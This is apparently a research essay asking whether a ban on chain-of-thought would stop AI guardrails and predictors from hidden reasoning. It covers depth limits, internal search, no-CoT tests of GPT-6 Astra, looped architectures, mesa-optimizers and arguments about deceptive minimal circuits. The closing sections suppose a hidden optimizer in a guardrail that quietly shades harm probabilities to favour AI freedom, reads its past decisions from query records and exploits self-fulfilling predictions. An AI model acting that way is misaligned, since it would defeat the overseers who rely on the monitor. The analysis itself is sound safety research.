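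The model's width rules out this exhaustive search. The model represents each token with 5,376 numbers, so at its full length of 128,000 tokens, a layer holds about 688 million numbers, fewer than one for each final position. For a 500-token question, a layer holds about 2.7 million. Neither adding layers nor any method of shortening chains would help much.

But a network doesn't have to consider every move. If a learned rule of thumb picks the three most promising moves at each turn, only 3⁶, or 729, final positions remain, and the same 500-token question leaves about 3,700 numbers for each, which could plausibly be enough. The chess network Leela, with only 15 layers, seems to follow its best line for up to about seven moves. A network with better rules of thumb can search less and look further ahead.

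A guardrail's work can have the same structure. To decide whether an agent's proposed action is dangerous, it might evaluate several actions the agent could take next, and several that could follow each of those. This search is only a few levels deep but has many branches, and a depth limit restricts that kind of search least.

### Searches that networks have learned

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training can find them. Saparov and colleagues tested whether it can in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), using a task very similar to the map of one-way streets that the missing experiment would need. They gave small transformers a list of streets on a map without loops, a start and a goal, and trained them to name the next junction on a route to the goal. The networks answered in one forward pass and learned only from the correct answers.

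The choice of training maps made a large difference. On randomly generated maps, the goal was usually only one or two streets away. A six-layer network trained on these maps did badly when the goal was farther away, even at distances that had occasionally appeared in training. Saparov and colleagues then built a training set with equal numbers of near and distant goals, designed so that shortcuts wouldn't work. The same kind of network, trained on 883 million of these examples, solved new maps with up to 41 junctions almost perfectly. A network trained on distances of up to 12 streets could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

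To find out how the networks worked, the researchers changed individual attention connections and checked which ones affected the answer. In almost all the cases they examined, the network stored a set of the junctions reachable from each junction. If the set for junction 1 includes 3, and the set for 3 includes 5, the next layer adds 5 to the set for 1. These sets could double in size at every layer, although the trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. The method didn't appear in a network with random weights.

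This is internal search in a network of fixed depth. The network computes where all the branches lead and selects the one that reaches the goal. This result is the best evidence so far that training on answers alone can produce this kind of search. However, the networks were tiny and, unlike most language models, could read their whole input in both directions.

The method became much harder to learn as the maps grew. With eight layers, almost no training runs succeeded on the larger maps. On maps of up to 31 junctions, making the network bigger didn't reliably reduce the training it needed. Saparov and colleagues also trained networks to continue a written record of a depth-first search, which follows one street after another and turns back at dead ends. A three-layer network could learn this, but it also struggled on larger maps, and increasing its size again didn't reduce the training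 needed. On this evidence, letting a network write out its search makes the search easier to learn, but larger maps remain difficult. The researchers say that much larger models, or training that starts with easier problems, might do better.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, are more optimistic about learning, but in a more idealised setting. They prove that two-layer transformers can learn to write out a depth-first search if the training data are suitably arranged. On a dense map of N junctions, the width needed for this search grows as N² with one layer, but as about N log N with two. With k layers, for k of at least three, the network can also look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) streets before it decides which way to write next. That is 5 streets with five layers and 129 with ten. A ban on chain-of-thought would remove the written search but leave the look-ahead,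 although they prove only that suitable weights for the look-ahead exist, not that training finds them.

Some maps also have an easier solution than search. If every link on a grid runs north or east, for example, a network can tell whether a route exists between two points by comparing their coordinates. Maps made of separate chains have no such layout, so the network would have to follow the links. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), networks learned almost perfectly which points on a grid have a route between them, but they generalised badly on separate chains.

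Ordinary training data probably resemble the random maps more than the balanced set, because most questions need little looking ahead and many have shortcuts. Banning chain-of-thought during training on such data would then favour rules of thumb and shallow look-ahead. A designer who wanted a predictor to be accurate on hard questions might add many questions on which shortcuts fail, and the results of Saparov and colleagues suggest that this would make hidden search much more likely.

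### Training in place of search

Amortization, which means preparing answers during training, can also replace some search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much. Jones used AlphaZero's training method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He then had them play with search trees of different sizes, from 512 positions down to one.

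On a 9-by-9 board, a network trained with ten times as much computing power needed only about one-fifteenth as much search during play to reach the same strength. Suppose a network needs to examine 512 positions per move to reach a certain strength. A network with ten times the training could match it by examining about 34 positions, and one with a hundred times the training would need only two or three. This tradeoff held down to a single position, where the network plays without any search program.

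The result surprised Jones, who had thought that play needed much less computation than training and hadn't expected computation in one to replace computation in the other so easily. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up. Training takes far more computation in total, but it happens once and every game uses the result. A developer whose predictor answers millions of questions could have a good reason to train it more so that each answer takes less computation, whether or not chain-of-thought is banned.

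Amortization weakens the claim that a network without written steps must be a poor planner. The depth limit restricts how much the network can compute after it receives a question, but not how much computation goes into training it beforehand. A developer could train it on answers that another system found through a long search. Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess transformer this way, using Stockfish, and a ban that covers only the model's own writing wouldn't prevent such training.

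Amortization is also the best outcome for the ban's supporters, because a network that has learned good answers in advance may not need to search at all. Jones measured how well the networks played but didn't look inside them, so some of the improvement could have come from search that moved into the activations. Replacing search with training also takes much more training as problems grow. Each additional row and column on the Hex board multiplied the training needed for perfect play by seven. If that continued, a 13-by-13 board would need about 2,400 times as much training as a 9-by-9 one, and a network that could do even a little searching of its own would have a clear advantage.

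## Does the depth limit hold in current models?

The depth limit that theorists have proved seems to lie far above the amount of hidden reasoning that current models do. The amount they can do in one forward pass has recently grown several times over, while OpenAI reports little change in the depth of its networks. This growth also happened without a ban on chain-of-thought, in models that OpenAI trains to reason in writing.

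### Half an hour of mathematics in one pass

The clearest measurement is of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well it solves competition mathematics problems without writing any steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the result as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Astra's horizon in a single forward pass was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

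To find a horizon, testers estimate how long each problem takes a person, record which ones the model solves, and fit a curve to the success rate. If a model solves 90% of five-minute problems, 50% of half-hour problems and 10% of three-hour problems, its horizon is half an hour. The horizon measures the difficulty of the problems and doesn't count the steps inside the network. A person may spend 25 of the 30 minutes on approaches that fail, while a network trained on many similar problems may recognise the right approach immediately.

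AISI warns that contamination may have inflated the estimate. If some of the problems were in Astra's training data, the model could have recalled their answers. Short testing time also limited the depth of AISI's analysis.

### A broader test

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* independently tests Astra on more kinds of task, using 37 of the benchmarks that Ward and colleagues had used to estimate GPT-5.5's horizon at about three minutes. On competition mathematics, the median estimate for Astra was 24 minutes, with a plausible range of 17 to 41. That agrees with AISI's figure, although contamination could have inflated both.

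The horizon across all the tasks is hard to estimate because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. Fitting a curve requires some tasks that the model usually fails, and the suite had too few long tasks. The testers therefore invented ten benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them.

| Short-answer benchmarks included | Estimated horizon |
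|---|---|
| All 31 real ones | 2.5 hours |
| The 31 real ones and ten invented ones | 19 minutes |
| Real ones, without those that Astra nearly always gets right | 9 minutes |

The testers think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. In the comments on the post, a reader objected that nothing in the data justifies the zeros, and that Astra might well solve half of the tasks that take people two to four hours. The testers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, so it is easy to imagine long benchmarks on which it would score zero. The reader preferred to conclude that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that if it had one, it would probably be above eight minutes. This is the weakest of these claims and the safest to use.

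The scores on individual benchmarks don't depend on the invented ones. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and several of them resemble search more than the mathematics does.

| Benchmark, answered without written steps | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London, a puzzle about planning moves | 37% | 70% |
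| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle with arithmetic clues | 3% | 15% |

Short chess puzzles and Tower of London problems require looking a few moves ahead, and this wide but shallow search suits a transformer. In sudoku and KenKen, each number restricts the next, so the chain of dependent steps can be long. Astra improved much more on chess and Tower of London than on sudoku and KenKen, which is consistent with it having become better at shallow search. But better heuristics would produce the same pattern, and the test measured only answers, so the chess score doesn't prove that Astra compares moves internally.

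The testers also added filler to the end of the user's message, in the form of the numbers from 1 up to some limit. With 500 numbers, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but the network can use the activations at those extra tokens as working space. The tokens add a lot of width but, as with Gemma, almost no depth, so Astra's existing layers were already deep enough to solve some of the problems it had been failing. A ban on what the model writes wouldn't prevent this, because the user supplies the filler.

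Both tests compare OpenAI's models only with one another, so they don't show whether other developers' models improved as much. Astra is also no longer the newest model, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

### How much deeper is Astra?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the only public figure for Astra's depth in a short statement responding to press reports. He wrote that the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, has a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in full in Raschka, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*). GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so one-pass ability has grown for more than three years while depth has at most doubled.

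The depths of Astra and Sol can be compared only loosely, because "within a factor of two" covers anything from half of GPT-4's depth to twice it. Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol. Even then, its horizon in mathematics grew more than its depth, by over eight times. Pachocki also didn't explain how he counted depth, and nobody outside OpenAI can check the figure. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a common measure that would make such statements comparable.

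Doubling a network's depth can also much more than double the size of the problems it can handle. In Merrill and Sabharwal's method for finding routes on a map, going from 32 layers to 64 raises the limit from 128 junctions to about 8 million, provided the network is wide enough. Pachocki's figure rules out hidden step-by-step chains hundreds of times longer than GPT-4's, but it is less informative about reasoning that a network can compress into fewer steps.

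Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), published three days after Astra's release, attributes part of the change to pretraining. He writes that as pretraining improves, models become much smarter even without putting their reasoning into words. If so, one-pass ability can keep rising as developers improve their data and use more computing power, even without adding layers.

Astra's hidden reasoning developed without a ban on chain-of-thought. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, including Astra, to produce a long chain-of-thought before they answer. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will stay weak at hidden reasoning because it is free to write. But the results are not evidence that a ban would have made Astra's hidden reasoning stronger, because OpenAI did not train a second Astra without written steps. Ward and colleagues had projected that models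 would reach a horizon of 25 minutes by 2030, and Astra may have reached it four years early, at least on mathematics.

### Where Astra still fails

Questions that chain several facts together show a limit much more clearly than the mathematics does. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without ...*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them questions of this kind, and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and Sol. The prompts were new, so neither model could have memorised the answers. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any run.

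One set of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is identified only as the person a city's airport is named after. The easiest version names the city, Belgrade. The other versions give increasingly long descriptions of the city, which the model must identify first.

| Starting point of the question | Links to follow | Astra | Sol |
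|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same capital, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same again, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Every version of the question leads through the same inventor to the same element, so the extra links cause the fall in Astra's accuracy. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five links when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. The test is informal and its questions are artificial, but it directly measures hidden serial reasoning.

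It also shows that a time horizon is a poor measure of depth. Subramani estimates that people who know the facts could answer these questions in under two minutes. In one pass, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people half an hour, yet still fail at a two-minute chain of facts, presumably because the mathematics depends more on recognising a method and less on a long series of separate lookups.

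Something other than the number of layers stops Astra at five links. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that a modern frontier model has about 100 layers. If each link takes one attention operation, as in the Gemma calculation, such a network could follow up to about 100 links. One possible cause of the earlier limit is a problem that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in small networks, where a fact may be stored in layers that the computation has already passed by the time the fact is needed. A network with that problem could get much better at hidden reasoning through training that stores facts in more useful places, or by going through its layers again.

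### Two ways to add hidden steps

Raschka explains recurrent depth using Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with 22 layers. After the 22nd layer, the activations pass through the whole stack again, so each token goes through 44 layers of computation, although the model stores the weights of only 22. Ouro-Thinking, from ByteDance, runs its 48 layers four times.

The number of loops doesn't have to be fixed. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, a 2025 paper that Raschka summarises, Geiping and colleagues trained a model with two opening layers, four shared layers that it repeats, and two closing layers. They randomly varied the number of loops during training so that whoever runs the model can choose it.

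| Model | Layers stored | Loops | Layers of computation per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Geiping and colleagues, short setting | 8 | 8 | 36 |
| Geiping and colleagues, long setting | 8 | 64 | 260 |

No readable token appears until the last loop ends, so opaque serial depth grows roughly in proportion to the last column. In the model by Geiping and colleagues, the operator can raise it sevenfold without retraining. Performance on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, levelled off after about eight loops, but performance on school mathematics and programming kept improving. Like the Sokoban network that benefits from extra time before its first move, this model can use extra computation on problems with several steps. The model may be searching, but any other step-by-step procedure would also benefit from extra loops.

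Recurrent depth lengthens the computation behind each token, but the model still has to write a token to start another forward pass. Continuous latent reasoning, which Hao and colleagues explored in 2024, removes that requirement. Instead of choosing a word, the model feeds the vector from its top layer back in at the bottom as the next input, so each vector adds a whole forward pass to the hidden chain. CODI, the model that handled short chains of arithmetic but took shortcuts on long ones, works this way. According to Astral Codex Ten, the attraction is that a vector of thousands of numbers can carry an intermediate result that a model would otherwise have to compress into words.

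The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, combines text with feedback of this kind. According to Raschka, the model writes a token as usual, but the next forward pass receives both that token and the final activations from the previous pass. The text remains readable, but it no longer interrupts the hidden chain of computation, because the activations also carry information from one pass to the next. Opaque serial depth therefore grows with the length of the answer, even though the model appears to be reasoning in writing.

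### The dispute over Astra's architecture

Shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture ...* (2026) repeated this and added that the method makes models cheaper to run and leaves part of their reasoning outside natural language. Pachocki made his statement about GPT-4 in response to what he called confused reporting. He gave a limit on depth but did not say whether Astra uses recurrent depth.

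| Claim about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| It learned to reason in writing through reinforcement learning | OpenAI's system card |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement |
| It uses recurrent depth | The Information, from an inside source |

Raschka, writing about a week after the release, found no official confirmation of recurrent depth but thought it highly likely. He pointed out that OpenAI could also have reached twice GPT-4's depth by adding ordinary layers. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra can loop only a little. Running a network as deep as GPT-4 four times or feeding back a long series of vectors would exceed that figure. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* accepts that the model is recurrent and treats the size of the step as the important question.

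Raschka and Subramani disagree about how much looping helps. Raschka credits Astra's performance mainly to better training methods and data, and thinks looping might help a little. Subramani suspects that even one extra loop is very useful for hidden reasoning, because the network gets another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers. He doesn't find greater general intelligence a satisfying explanation, because he thinks some specific mechanism must allow the additional steps.

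Research on smaller models gives Subramani's idea some support. In experiments from 2025 that Raschka describes, repeating layers hardly changed how much information a network could store but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that running the same layers twice helped their small networks combine facts. But neither result shows how much looping contributed to Astra, if it loops at all. To measure that, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a similar model without loops.

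Whether Astra loops affects how reassuring a depth limit is. If it doesn't, better training alone has greatly increased what a network can do in a single pass of roughly conventional depth. If it does, a modest increase in depth may have been enough to extend hidden reasoning from two or three links to four or five. Either way, a designer can't safely assume that a network of ordinary depth has no room for more hidden reasoning.

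### Would a ban make loops more attractive?

Developers already have a reason to use recurrent depth, even in models that can write out their reasoning. Raschka reports a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models with about the same number of parameters, memory needs and computation per token. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice. The researchers estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less computation in training to predict text as well as the ordinary ones.

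A ban on written steps would make that advantage larger. The developers of Nanbeige stopped at two loops because a third brought only a small improvement, slowed training and made it less stable. A model that can write has less need for a third loop, because it can also get more serial steps by writing a few more tokens. A ban would remove that option, so a third loop might be worth the slower and less stable training.

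There is only weak evidence that hidden and written steps can replace each other in this way. When researchers added the full-bandwidth feedback to a one-billion-parameter model, it wrote shorter reasoning on MATH-500 and was at least as accurate. But the effect disappeared after further training to follow instructions, and the researchers didn't test whether extra ordinary layers would have shortened the reasoning just as much.

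A training ban that covered only text would therefore push developers towards designs with greater opaque serial depth than the models it was meant to improve on. A full ban prevents this by excluding loops as well, but it doesn't limit the number of layers. A developer could replace Nanbeige's two passes through 22 layers with one pass through 44 different ones. The network would have the same depth and need about the same computation, but it would store twice as many layers. That is practical for one extra loop, but matching the longest setting used by Geiping and colleagues would take 260 separate layers.

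## Would hidden search bring goals of its own?

A network can search inside its activations without having any goals for the world. The objection requires both the search and the goals, because the designer hoped to avoid a system that pursues goals in the world, and a network that searches only to predict more accurately isn't one. In a predictor that answers with one probability, hidden search would most likely be aimed only at predicting accurately, but the arguments that it must be have gaps.

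### What the search compares

Every search needs a criterion for ranking candidates. In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger treats that criterion as a kind of objective. In this limited sense, all internal search has an objective. Whether the objective is dangerous depends on what the network ranks and how it uses the result.

Suppose a predictor has to estimate how likely a regulator is to approve a reactor by June. It could search in at least three ways.

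| What the network compares | Criterion | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Possible causes of a delay | Fit with the evidence | Adjusts the estimate |
| The chief engineer's options | The engineer's aims | Predicts what the engineer will do |
| Its own possible answers | What each answer would lead people to do | Decides which answer to return |

A network is goal-directed in Bengio and colleagues' sense only if it compares its own answers by their effects, because it then prefers one outcome in the world to another. For example, it might return 90% instead of 30% because the higher figure would keep investors in the project. It would need a model of who reads its answers and how they react, and a preference about what happens next. Training on a fixed body of data doesn't directly reward any of this, because nothing that happens after an answer affects the score.

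Searching through causes is an ordinary subroutine, much as a navigation program searches for the shortest route but has no goal of getting the driver to follow it.

The search through the engineer's options is harder to classify because its criterion concerns the world. The engineer wants to avoid a delay, and the network has to rank the options as the engineer would. But that goal is part of the network's description of the engineer, and the network uses the result to make a forecast. The goal would become the predictor's own only if the network also used it to choose its answer.

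### Steering without search

A system can also steer events without searching. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes two kinds of optimization. A selection process considers many candidates and keeps the best, and only its final output matters. A control process acts as it goes, like a heat-seeking missile that adjusts its course as its sensors track the target. The missile can't try one path and then go back and try another. Demski calls the learned versions of these processes mesa-search and mesa-control.

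A guardrail could contain a very simple form of mesa-control. Suppose it had learned to lower its estimate of harm whenever an action would give an AI system more freedom. It wouldn't compare any plans, but its answers would consistently push events toward more freedom for AI systems. Researchers who looked only for internal search would miss this rule, and a limit on depth would hardly affect it, because it takes so little computation.

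Mesa-control usually seems less worrying than mesa-search, since a fixed rule can't invent a new strategy when circumstances change. Demski's early definition of mesa-control was so broad that it could apply to almost any competent system, including one that works like a thermostat or one that memorizes effective interventions. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski therefore narrows it to exclude totally myopic systems, which roughly means those that look no further than the answer they are giving. A highly competent question-answerer of this kind wouldn't be steering the world even if it were misaligned.

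For example, a predictor might learn to estimate what experts would say about the reactor instead of what will happen. That would be the wrong criterion, and people who relied on the predictor could make expensive mistakes. But it wouldn't favour any outcome for the reactor, so its errors wouldn't be part of a plan to bring one about. Total myopia is close to what the Scientist AI designers want, although Demski isn't sure how to define it.

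### A mesa-optimizer that only fits a line

Some researchers use "mesa-optimizer" for something with no aims in the world. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers from simple simulated systems. They proposed that, within a forward pass, the network fits a small model to the earlier items and uses it to predict the next one.

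For a sequence of single numbers, the small model can be one multiplier, Φ. The model predicts that each number is Φ times the one before, and fitting means finding the Φ that makes this squared error small:

L(Φ) = Σ ½ (next number − Φ × current number)², summed over the pairs seen so far.

Suppose the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4. The pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the best multiplier is 2 and the prediction should be 8. Gradient descent, the method that developers use to train networks, can find it by starting at Φ = 0 and repeatedly moving in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, it goes like this:

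| Steps taken | Φ | Error L(Φ) | Predicted next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.156 | 7 |

The network's own weights don't change during this process. Φ exists only in the activations, and the network fits a new Φ for each sequence.

von Oswald and colleagues prove that one layer of a simplified kind of attention can carry out one such step, for every position in the sequence at once. Stacking these layers gives a slow and biased method, so they also construct a better one, in which several layers first transform the data so that a single step lands close to the best fit. In the example, this amounts to dividing by the sum of the squared inputs, 1² + 2² = 5. A step size of 1/5 takes Φ from 0 to 2 immediately.

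Both constructions need neighbouring items combined in one token, but the researchers' ordinary input format keeps them separate. After training, a probe could read the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output, so the network had learned to combine the items itself. This fits the theory, though the probe alone doesn't show that later layers take gradient steps. From their wider experiments, von Oswald and colleagues conclude that the trained networks contain a gradient-based learning mechanism that spans several layers. They call it a mesa-optimizer because it arose through training rather than being designed.

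It is debatable whether the mechanism meets the definition of a mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), since a gradient step follows a slope instead of comparing candidates. The mechanism does have an objective, which is to reduce the error on numbers already in the input. But its answers can't change those numbers, so it has nothing in the world to pursue. Finding a mesa-optimizer in a transformer therefore doesn't show that the transformer has goals.

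A useful predictor ought to have a mechanism like this. If a query lists the regulator's last 20 decisions, the predictor should be able to find a pattern in them and apply it to the reactor. The mechanism works in one forward pass, without written steps or loops, so even a full ban on them would not remove it.

### The case against hidden agendas

In their Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that hidden goals would be at a disadvantage. They say some theories in their world model might explain the data well but also contain hidden directives, and they expect two penalties to keep such theories rare.

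One penalty comes from the prior, which halves a theory's probability for each extra bit in its description. Ten bits of "agentic instructions" would divide that probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Elaborate agentic behaviour would probably need many more than ten bits.

The other penalty comes from limited computing power. The inference network never has enough to do more than approximate the right answers, so any computation it used for a long-term plan to take over would make its predictions less precise somewhere else.

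Bengio and colleagues use an example from physics to show how limited computation affects which theories a network favors. Quantum mechanics describes molecules more accurately than chemistry does, but the network can't work out its predictions for a large molecule. The network's rough approximations make quantum mechanics look like a poor fit to the data, so chemical theories that need less computation gain weight. A theory that required extra computation for a hidden plan should lose weight in the same way. They add that researchers still need to understand this threat better.

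These penalties apply to different parts of the system. The prior covers the theories that the world model generates, while the hidden search in the objection would develop in the weights of the inference network. No comparable prior penalizes weights that take longer to describe. Bengio and colleagues recommend making this network as large as the developer can afford, because it can always learn more from synthetic data. The defence against an agenda in the weights therefore has to rely mainly on scarce computation.

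Even for theories, ten bits is a small penalty once there is much data. If the agentic part of a theory adds k bits to its description and improves its predictions by g bits per item over n items, then

odds against the plain theory = 2^(n × g − k).

A gain of 0.01 bits per item means the theory assigns each item only about 0.7% more probability. Over 10,000 items, the gain adds up to 100 bits.

| Change in prediction per item | Number of items | Extra description | Odds of the agentic theory against the plain one |
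|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 bits worse | 10,000 | 10 bits | 1 to about a million |
| None | 10,000 | 10 bits | 1 to 1,024 |
| 0.01 bits better | 10,000 | 10 bits | About 10²⁷ to 1 |
| 0.01 bits better | 100,000 | 1,000 bits | Even |

The defence therefore works only if the agentic part is useless for prediction, which is doubtful when the data describe people who plan. A theory that represents the chief engineer as someone trying to avoid a delay will predict the engineer's next letter better than a list of the engineer's habits would. This improvement in prediction can easily outweigh the extra bits needed to describe aims and planning.

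A defender can reply that predicting a planner isn't the same as being one. Planning machinery helps to predict the engineer, so only the instruction to apply it to the predictor's own answers is penalised without any gain in accuracy. This is a good reply, but it also implies a smaller penalty. Bengio and colleagues expect an agenda to need many bits because agentic behaviour is elaborate. Here the elaborate part is already present because it helps prediction, so the remaining instruction might be short.

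Averaging over theories gives some further protection. Suppose the honest theory puts the chance of harm at 30%, and a theory with an agenda, which has 1/1,024 of the honest theory's weight, puts it at zero. The average is 29.97%, so the agenda has almost no effect. However, the penalty applies to each agenda separately. Ten bits can encode 1,024 instructions, and if all of them were agendas, together they would have as much weight as the honest theory. Most would presumably be meaningless or push in conflicting directions, but nobody knows how many would remain.

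The protection also depends on the network approximating the average well. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training can miss whole groups of good theories, just as someone who can measure altitude only where they stand might never find some mountains. If training misses the group that contains the honest theory, giving the agenda a small prior weight does not help.

The computing penalty may be small as well. To use invented figures, suppose that doubling the size of the inference network reduces its error by 5%, and that a hidden planner takes up 1% of the network. Losing that 1% would raise the error by only about 0.07%. If the average error is one bit per item, the planner adds about 7 bits of error over 10,000 items and 740 over a million. That would matter in an exact comparison, but during training it would put only very weak pressure on the network to drop the planner. A planner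 of fixed size would also take up a smaller share of a larger network, and one that reused parts of the model of the engineer would take up even less.

### Do limits on computation favour honest models?

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked a more theoretical version of this question, whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain an optimizer with aims of its own. He suspected that it could not. A system that predicts well only because this serves another aim has to work out whether predicting well still serves that aim. A smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just predict. The question is directly relevant to the ban because a single forward pass severely limits computation.

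*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) explains why preferring short programs doesn't protect against deception in the way that penalizing running time might. A short program can be a powerful optimizer with a simple objective, and most simple objectives aren't what the developer wants. If good performance in training helps such a program get selected, it may perform well until it can safely stop. But it has to keep checking whether training is over, which takes time that an honest program doesn't need. Penalizing running time might therefore eliminate deceptive programs.

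Hubinger argues that this doesn't always work, because the fastest solution to some problems is to learn. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some tasks supply their own training data, such as "classify this image according to these labelled examples".
2. For a large enough set of these tasks, the smallest circuit would first search for a model that fits the examples and then run that model.
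3. On at least one task, the model it finds might be deceptive.
4. Combining the tasks into one gives a single problem whose smallest circuit produces deceptive behaviour.

The outer circuit has no wasted parts, but the limit on its size doesn't guarantee anything about the model inside it. The circuit searches for a model it can find quickly, which may not be one that runs quickly.

A reader replied that the smallest circuit wouldn't need to learn anything, because it could contain the right policy for each task and a test to identify the task. The pressure that removes deceptive reasoning would also remove the search and leave only its result. Hubinger answered that this stops being efficient as the number of tasks grows. If each stored policy takes 100 gates and a general learning procedure takes 50,000, storing policies takes fewer gates than learning for 100 tasks but twice as many for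 1,000. The reader accepted that a simple table would fail with enough tasks but still expected good heuristics to beat a general search.

Another reader noticed that the proof doesn't depend on any property of deception, or even on the circuit doing search. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, some single task also has a smallest circuit that misbehaves. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than the post suggested, and said the discussion of search was meant to make the proof's premise plausible. The disagreement is therefore over whether that premise is true, which no theorem settles.

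A small circuit can also come to contain an adversary without any learning, because it has to predict one. Suppose a developer wants the smallest circuit that predicts an opponent's moves over a series of games. The opponent knows this and plays the early games in the style of an agent that sets traps for later. The circuit has to represent that agent to predict its moves, and a developer who relies on the predictions falls into the traps. The hostile strategy comes from the data, so removing unnecessary gates doesn't remove it.

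Neither side's conclusion transfers easily to a trained transformer. Gradient descent doesn't minimize circuit size, and a transformer does the same number of calculations in every forward pass, so dropping a hidden plan would free capacity for better predictions but wouldn't save time. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* makes a similar point about the opposite worry, that training favours search because search programs are compact. That argument is much weaker when every candidate program uses a fixed amount of computation and training doesn't strongly favour short descriptions.

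Hubinger's assumption also looks less worrying for a predictor that answers in one pass. Such a predictor learns from data in the query, as the transformers of von Oswald and colleagues do, but it fits only a small regression, and a regression with a few parameters can't detect whether training is over. The counterexample needs an inner search over models complex enough to deceive. A single pass has little room for that search, while a model that can write at length or loop its activations has much more.

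### What a hidden optimizer could do with one probability

Suppose a hidden optimizer still develops in a guardrail under a full ban on chain-of-thought. It would have one forward pass per query, enough for only a short plan, and its only output would be a probability. It would also have no memory between queries, which Bengio and colleagues expect to stop it from keeping a lasting record of its goals and situation.

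Without memory, the optimizer can't track its progress or adapt a plan from one query to the next, but it may still have a goal. A goal can be fixed in the weights, which are the same for every query. Every copy of the predictor would then act on that goal without needing to communicate. One example is the rule that lowers the estimate of harm whenever an action gives an AI system more freedom.

It might recover some of that ability from the queries. Bengio and colleagues warn that a hidden agent could try to infer its situation from the query. A guardrail's queries are likely to be informative, because judging an agent's next action usually requires a record of its earlier ones. If the record shows which actions the guardrail blocked, the predictor can read its own past decisions. A transformer with a full record can recompute much of what a network with memory would have stored.

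But a record is less useful to a hidden optimizer than private memory, because people decide what goes into the record. The optimizer also couldn't make a random choice in one query, keep it secret and act on it later, since no trace of the choice would survive unless it affected the answer.

Bengio and colleagues suggest leaving any reference to the AI itself out of the query or, where that isn't possible, asking about a hypothetical world in which the AI has no effect on anything. But leaving out a guardrail's past decisions can hide evidence. An agent that tries the same forbidden action in five different forms is more suspicious than one that tries it once, and the guardrail can't detect the repetition if the query omits the blocked attempts.

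A single probability can still have large effects when software acts on it. If the software blocks any action with at least a 1% chance of causing harm, and the predictor returns 0.9% when the true chance is 1.1%, the action goes ahead. Checking outcomes would rarely expose such a small error, because distinguishing a harm rate of 1.1% from one of 0.9% with reasonable confidence would take about 10,000 similar actions.

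Accurate training limits this kind of bias, because wrong estimates raise the error wherever the data cover the question. A hidden optimizer would have more freedom where training doesn't determine a single right answer, as with self-fulfilling predictions. If the predictor announces a 90% chance that the regulator will approve the reactor, investors may stay and make approval about that likely. If it announces 20%, they may leave, and 20% may turn out to be right. Both answers would then be accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which the predictor gives.

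Bengio and colleagues propose removing this choice by asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. A guardrail needs this method less, because it estimates how much harm an action would do if carried out. Its estimate affects whether the action happens, but usually not how harmful the action would be.

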